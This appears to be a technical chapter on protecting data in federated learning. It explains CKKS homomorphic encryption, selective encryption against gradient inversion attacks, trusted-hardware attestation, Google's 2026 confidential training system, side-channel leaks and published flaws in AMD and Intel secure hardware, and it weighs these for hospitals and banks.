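### Adding up numbers the server cannot read

Suppose silos A, B and C again hold 3, 5 and 4, and share the secret key 7. To encrypt its value, each silo picks a random number a and sends a along with the sum of 7a and its value.

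| Silo | Value | Random number a | 7a + value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 87 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 145 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 67 |
| Sum | 12 | 41 | 299 |

The server adds up the last two columns and returns 41 and 299. Any silo can then subtract 7 · 41 = 287 from 299 to get 12.

This toy version is easy to break, since 87 divided by 12 already gives the key away. CKKS, the usual scheme for machine learning, replaces the single numbers with lists of thousands, lets them wrap around at a fixed maximum and adds small random errors. Because of the errors, decryption is only approximate, as in this formula from *A Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Method for Heterogeneous Clients* (2025):

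Dec(Enc(m₁) ⊕ Enc(m₂)) ≈ m₁ + m₂

Here ⊕ is the addition of encrypted values. The errors are normally far too small to affect training. CKKS also has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt values but that cannot decrypt them. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the server can multiply an encrypted update by an ordinary number. The server can therefore give larger hospitals more weight.

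### Who holds the key

The server must not have the secret key, which leaves three common arrangements:

- **All silos share it.** The server sees neither the updates nor the finished model, but one dishonest silo can decrypt everyone's updates if it obtains the encrypted messages.
- **A separate key server holds it.** The main server adds up the updates and the key server decrypts the total. The protection fails if the two collude.
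- **Each silo holds a part.** In *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* (2026), every device contributes a partial decryption of the sum. No single party can decrypt anything, but a hospital that goes offline at the wrong moment can hold up the round.

A dishonest server can also pass off one update as the sum. If it returns only A's encrypted numbers, 12 and 87, the key holder decrypts A's update, 3, and can't tell from the encrypted numbers that B and C are missing. Silos can prevent this if each holds part of the key. They send one another their encrypted updates and add them up themselves before helping to decrypt the sum.

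The decrypted sum reveals the same information as it would under secure aggregation, so it still needs noise. If the silos hold the key, the server can add encrypted noise to the sum. This protects the silos from one another as long as the server does not disclose the noise to any of them.

### What encryption costs

The wireless-channel study measured the size and speed of CKKS encryption on a fast laptop processor. At the smaller setting, one encrypted message was 109 kilobytes and took 24 milliseconds. Each device in the study sends a single number per round, so encryption made its messages about 13,600 times as large. This increase is extreme because an encrypted message of that size can hold 2,048 numbers, and the devices use it for only one.

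With every place filled, encryption would enlarge an ordinary update about 14 times. A 100-megabyte update from a model with 25 million parameters would grow to 1.4 gigabytes and take about five minutes to encrypt. If each silo holds a part of the key, the partial decryptions add 50% more traffic. A hospital that trains for hours between rounds could accept this overhead. At the same speed, an update from a model with a billion parameters would grow to 54 gigabytes and take over three hours to encrypt each round, though several processors could share the work.

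The extra computation that encryption requires also depends on how the data is divided. Zorz (2026), in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, reports on a dissertation by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel, who divided about 21,800 heart recordings among simulated hospitals. Encryption hardly changed diagnostic accuracy, but it added roughly 30 per cent to the computation when each hospital had different patients with the same kinds of measurements. It added about 450 per cent when hospitals held different information about the same patients, and 1,200 per cent in the most complicated arrangement.

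Encrypting less often is one way to reduce the overhead. *FedHENet* (2026) trains in a single round, and encryption multiplied the amount of data its participants sent by 2.25 and increased computing time by less than 5 per cent.

Encrypting updates with CKKS limits the benefit of compressing them. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) points out that CKKS does not support sparse vectors and that a popular software library for it accepts only 64-bit numbers. A silo using that library therefore saves nothing by rounding its update to two bits per entry before encrypting it.

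### Encrypting only part of the update

Selective encryption encrypts the entries that matter most to an attacker and sends the rest in readable form. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, compared four ways of choosing those entries:

- how strongly the gradient entry reacts to changes in the record (sensitivity)
- the size of the gradient entry
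- the size of the model parameter
- the product of the gradient entry and the parameter

The table shows the smallest share of entries that a participant had to encrypt to stop each attack. LAMP and DAGER reconstruct text. Gu and colleagues considered an image safe at an LPIPS score of 0.3 or more, and a text safe when the attack recovered at most 20 per cent of single tokens.

| Attack and model | Sensitivity | Gradient size | Parameter size | Product |
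|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 image attack, small network | 30% | 20% | Not reached | 20% |
| 2020 image attack, larger network | 30% | 20% | Not reached | 30% |
| LAMP, BERT | Not reached | 40% | Not reached | 60% |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | Not reached | 10% | Not reached | 50% |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.2% | 4% |

Choosing which entries to encrypt by gradient size worked best overall and needs no extra computation, since the participant has already computed the gradient. Sensitivity took half an hour to compute for the larger image network. Choosing entries by their part of the model worked poorly. LAMP still recovered 71 per cent of tokens when all of GPT-2's attention layers were encrypted. Encrypting a fifth of the 100-megabyte update, rather than all of it, would reduce the total from 1.4 gigabytes to about 350 megabytes.

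These tests used ten images and five or ten texts per dataset, and tested one record at a time. An LPIPS score of 0.3 is also easy to reach, since even undefended images in the 2021 comparison averaged 0.45.

Encrypting only part of a gradient can still expose the input, as the fully connected layer shows. Two neurons had bias gradients of −0.4 and 0.2 and weight gradients of (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20) and (0.04, 0.16, 0.10). If the silo encrypts the four numbers largest in magnitude, the server can still read (0.04, 0.16, 0.10), which is the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) at a fifth of its brightness. If the silo encrypts only −0.32, the server can calculate it, because the first neuron's weight gradients are −2 times the second's.

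Gradients from short texts follow similar regularities, so an attacker could probably fill in scattered gaps there too. The low figures for DAGER are therefore unconvincing, and Gu and colleagues did not test TIGER, which is more robust.

They give a lower bound on the attacker's error, but its derivation assumes that the attacker's reconstruction produces random values in the encrypted positions. An attacker who found the true record would produce the correct values there, and the bound would fall to zero. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) also analyses partial encryption, but only for a server that does not change the model's architecture.

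Clients can reduce computation further by encrypting only the final layer's gradients, which directly expose the labels. Zhang and Chow (2024) still recovered the labels in *GDBR*. Suppose an untrained model gives three diagnoses a probability of 0.33 each, and the second is correct, so the label is (0, 1, 0). The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's three scores is the probabilities minus the label, or (0.33, −0.67, 0.33). Subtracting this gradient from the probabilities gives the label.

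Encryption hides the final layer's gradient, but the same slopes also shape the gradient of the layer before it. In the first round, the server knows the weights connecting the two layers because it sent out the starting model, and it estimates the remaining quantities from public or even artificial data. The attack recovered how often each label occurred in batches of up to 512 records, which in a hospital would be a count of diagnoses. It works mainly in the first round, so a federation that wants to encrypt only part of its updates should at least encrypt the whole first update.

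### SelectiveShield

An encrypted sum works position by position, so all silos have to encrypt the same entries, although their most sensitive entries differ. Li, Yan and Liu (2025), in *SelectiveShield*, let participants negotiate. Each marks the entries with the highest Fisher information, which is roughly the squared gradient. The participants compare their lists and sort the entries into three zones:

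1. If enough participants marked an entry, everyone encrypts it.
2. If a participant marked an entry but too few others did, that participant keeps it to itself and uses its own value.
3. Participants clip the remaining entries and add noise to them.

One server adds up the updates, and a second, trusted server decrypts the total. With 20 participants, models trained with SelectiveShield correctly classified up to 41.6 per cent of photographs from 100 categories, compared with 32.9 per cent for the best of four other defences. With ten categories, the figures were 58.7 and 57.1 per cent. Some of the gain probably comes from the entries that participants keep, which let each model adapt to local data.

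Li and colleagues also switched off the noise and ran an attack that infers labels:

| Entries encrypted | Attacker knew which labels were present | Attacker knew how often each occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 28.6% | 40% | 0% |
| 4.9% | 40% | 0% |
| 2.3% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.45% | 90% | 20% |
| None | 100% | 60% |

So encrypting about 5 per cent of entries blunted this attack, while 2 per cent did little to hide which labels were present.

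The stated ε of 1 is harder to accept, because it covers only the third zone. The encrypted entries, which are the most revealing, receive no noise, and every participant gets the exact sum of these entries in the new model. The participants also openly exchange their lists of sensitive entries, which depend on the data. A hospital that used SelectiveShield would need to add noise to the encrypted entries too, and either agree on the zones using public data or count the lists towards its ε.

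### How trusted hardware proves what it runs

Trusted hardware keeps a program and its memory separate from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the cloud operator's own tools. It encrypts the memory, so someone who copies it gets only unreadable data. Participants still need to know which program is inside. They find out through remote attestation, which *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* describes for Intel's version of the hardware:

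1. The processor computes a hash of the running program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has endorsed.
2. The participant checks the signature, which shows that the report comes from genuine hardware.
3. The participant compares the hash with that of a program whose code it trusts.
4. If they match, it sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

Unlike encrypted addition, this allows any computation. The program can clip, discard suspicious updates and add noise, and then delete the inputs.

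### Google's system of October 2026

Google's earlier system for the Gboard keyboard combined secure aggregation with distributed noise. Phones computed the gradients, and nobody outside Google could verify what the server did. A replacement, which the company announced on 2 October 2026 in Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, moves the training itself into trusted hardware. The phones now upload their training data in encrypted form. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same title, describe the procedure:

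1. The phone obtains a public key from a key service that itself runs on trusted hardware.
2. It checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and a policy. The policy contains the complete training program and the hashes of the software that will run it.
3. It encrypts its data, ties the data to that policy and uploads it.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to machines that prove they are running a program the policy allows. The keys expire after a set time, for example 30 days.
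5. The program trains the model inside the protected machines, adds noise and releases only the protected results.

The key service also prevents the operator from repeating a round to average out the noise. Suppose the program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The key service lets it resume from any round between 200 and 205 but no earlier, so it can never publish the model from round 200 twice.

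Google reports the privacy cost as zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which uses a single number, ρ. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit (here, one device's data),

D_α( M(D) ‖ M(D′) ) ≤ ρ · α for every α > 1

D_α, the Rényi divergence, measures how far apart the probabilities of the outputs are, and a larger α gives more weight to the outputs where they differ most. For a single release with normally distributed noise, ρ = 1/(2σ²), where σ is the noise multiplier. The values for successive releases add up, which makes ρ convenient for training in many rounds. A standard formula converts it to the more familiar parameters:

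ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ))

| | Earlier system | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to a Japanese model | 8.5 million devices | 17.8 million uploads |
| Privacy cost ρ of an English model | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| The same cost as ε, with δ at one in ten billion | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Training time of the English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Google tested the English models on groups of 3.5 million devices each. People typed equally fast with both models and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about equally often. Cutting the privacy loss to a third sounds like a bigger improvement than the change in ε, which fell by less than half. Still, achieving this in less time and with no loss of quality is a considerable achievement.

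Much of the gain comes from better scheduling. In the earlier system, a phone had to be charging, connected and selected at the right moment, and 20.5 million available phones never received a task. The new server collects the uploads first, so it can spread each phone's contributions evenly over the training run. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each phone took part at most three times, down from eight, and its contributions were at least 1,822 rounds apart, up from 561. The same ρ therefore required 46 per cent less noise.

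### What would carry over to hospitals and banks

The scheduling gain would not apply to five hospitals that are always available and already take part in every round. Adding the noise once instead of five times would still help them, because it reduces the noise by a factor of 2.2.

Many of them could not upload their records in any case. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026), a guide to American rules on health data, recommends federated learning for institutions that "cannot or will not centralize" such records. An encrypted record on someone else's server has still left the hospital, and whether that is legal depends on the country and the contract. Model size is another obstacle. Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, but even ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, is larger.

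Silos can avoid both problems by training locally and using trusted hardware only to combine the updates. *zkFL-Health* (2025) proposes this for hospitals, which would trust the hardware's manufacturer but not the server's operator. The protected program then only has to sum and clip the updates and add noise, so large models are easier to handle.

*Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement in two federations, one on three research farms in New York for six months and the other on ten Californian weather stations for ten months. Each site verified the server's program before training. Protecting the server added less than 2 per cent to the time per round, and never more than about a third of a second. The sites trained on Raspberry Pis, which are slow, so the percentage would be higher for a hospital with fast machines.

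The scores below run from 0 to 1. The farms' models outlined plants in photographs, and the weather stations' models predicted how much water the soil and plants would lose.

| Training | Farms | Weather stations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst site alone | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Best site alone | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Federation without noise | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Noise inside trusted hardware, ε of about 10 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
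| Noise at each site | 0.55 (ε = 100) | 0.83 (ε = 63) |

Lei and colleagues emphasise that the protected models beat the worst site by 22 and 9 per cent. However, the best site would have done slightly better by training alone, and the same might be true of a large hospital with good data.

The table probably exaggerates the disadvantage of local noise. If three farms each add the full amount, the total noise should be only 1.7 times as strong as with a trusted server. Local noise at ε = 100 should therefore have damaged the model less than central noise at ε = 10, but it did far more damage. The two versions must have differed in something besides where the noise was added, perhaps in what they clipped.

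### What an operator can learn from outside

An operator who cannot read a machine's protected memory can still observe how the machine behaves. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), written by Google staff, examines such side channels in Google's own platform. It considers a program that counts users by app and type of phone and splits the counting among several protected machines.

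In one attack, an insider registers five fake users, each reporting an Android phone and a different app. If the target uses Reddit on Android, that combination is already in the table, and the machine's encrypted message to the next machine is 190 bytes. If the target uses Reddit on an iPhone, the table needs a new row, and the message is 217 bytes. The insider can tell from the message's length which phone the target uses, without decrypting anything. A second attack gets the same information from memory use, which grows in steps. The insider fills the table to just below the next step and watches whether the target's data triggers it.

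Bell-Clark and colleagues have closed the first channel by adding a random amount of padding to each message. For the second, they propose randomising when the table grows. They leave four others to future research: the timing of messages, which data the program reads or writes, which instructions it runs, and when encrypted memory changes.

The study covers counting, not training. Message length should be less of a problem in training, because a sum of gradients has the same size whatever the records contain. The other channels could still leak information, for instance if the program handles some records differently from others. A program that only adds up fixed-length updates gives an observer less to see than one that trains on raw records, which is another reason for hospitals to prefer it.

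### Relying on the chip maker

Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the two technologies Google's system runs on. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against an attacker who controls the software that manages a cloud provider's virtual machines. Such an attacker can change one setting to make the security processor work with outdated data, then switch a protected machine into debug mode and read its memory. The attack works every time, needs no physical access and succeeds on machines that have passed attestation. AMD acknowledged the flaw and issued an advisory. Intel's TDX, the other technology, is not affected.

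*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a related flaw that also lets an attacker forge attestation reports. A participant would then see a valid signature for a program that was not running.

Intel's hardware has failed in other ways. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, a device costing under $1,000 that plugs into a server and records its memory traffic. The researchers used it to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. Someone with such a key could run any program on an ordinary computer and present it as protected. The attack requires physical access, so hospitals should be wary of keeping the machine in a building owned by one member or by a company that wants their data.

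Manufacturers do not promise to prevent every attack. After other researchers traced memory access on Intel's hardware, AMD said in its *TDXRay* statement that such side channels were outside its own product's threat model, and advised software developers to write programs that do not leak in this way. Lei and colleagues likewise exclude hardware attacks and rely on the cloud provider to install updates, which is a problem when the provider is the party participants distrust. Google's policies can specify minimum firmware versions, so that the key service refuses keys to outdated machines, but this does not protect against flaws that have no fix yet.

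An attacker who breaks into a server that holds uploaded records gets the records, but one who breaks into a server that only combines updates gets the updates and still has to invert them. Truda shuffles updates in a secret order to guard against the second kind of break-in.

### Someone has to read the program

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program protects anyone. Daly and colleagues' paper illustrates how developers use the system with a short program that adds up a value from each device and then adds a random whole number between −10 and 10. The program would pass every check in the procedure, but it does not limit how much one device can contribute, so a value of 5,000 would be plainly visible in the total. The example is not meant for real data, and a competent reader would quickly spot the problem, but a phone cannot detect it by comparing hashes.

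Google publishes the code, and outsiders can rebuild the software and compare the hashes. Phone owners have to hope that some expert does this. Some inputs, such as settings the operator supplies during training, remain private, so anyone reviewing the code has to establish that the guarantee holds for every possible value of those inputs.

Hospitals and banks are in a better position because they can commission the program themselves, and a program that only combines updates can be short. They should agree that no member uploads anything until an auditor has approved the exact version. Every change then requires a new review and a new hash at every site, as Lei and colleagues found, unless the sites accept any version listed in a public log.

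### Where to add the noise

Silos that use trusted hardware can let the protected program add all the noise, or each can add a share before sending its update. The model is equally accurate either way. If five hospitals each add a share and the hardware fails, every exposed update still carries 45 per cent of the intended noise, compared with none if the program was supposed to add it. But hospitals that collude can subtract their own shares from the published result, which they cannot do with noise generated inside the hardware. Hospitals should therefore add the noise themselves if they trust one another more than the hardware, and leave it to the protected program if they trust the hardware more.
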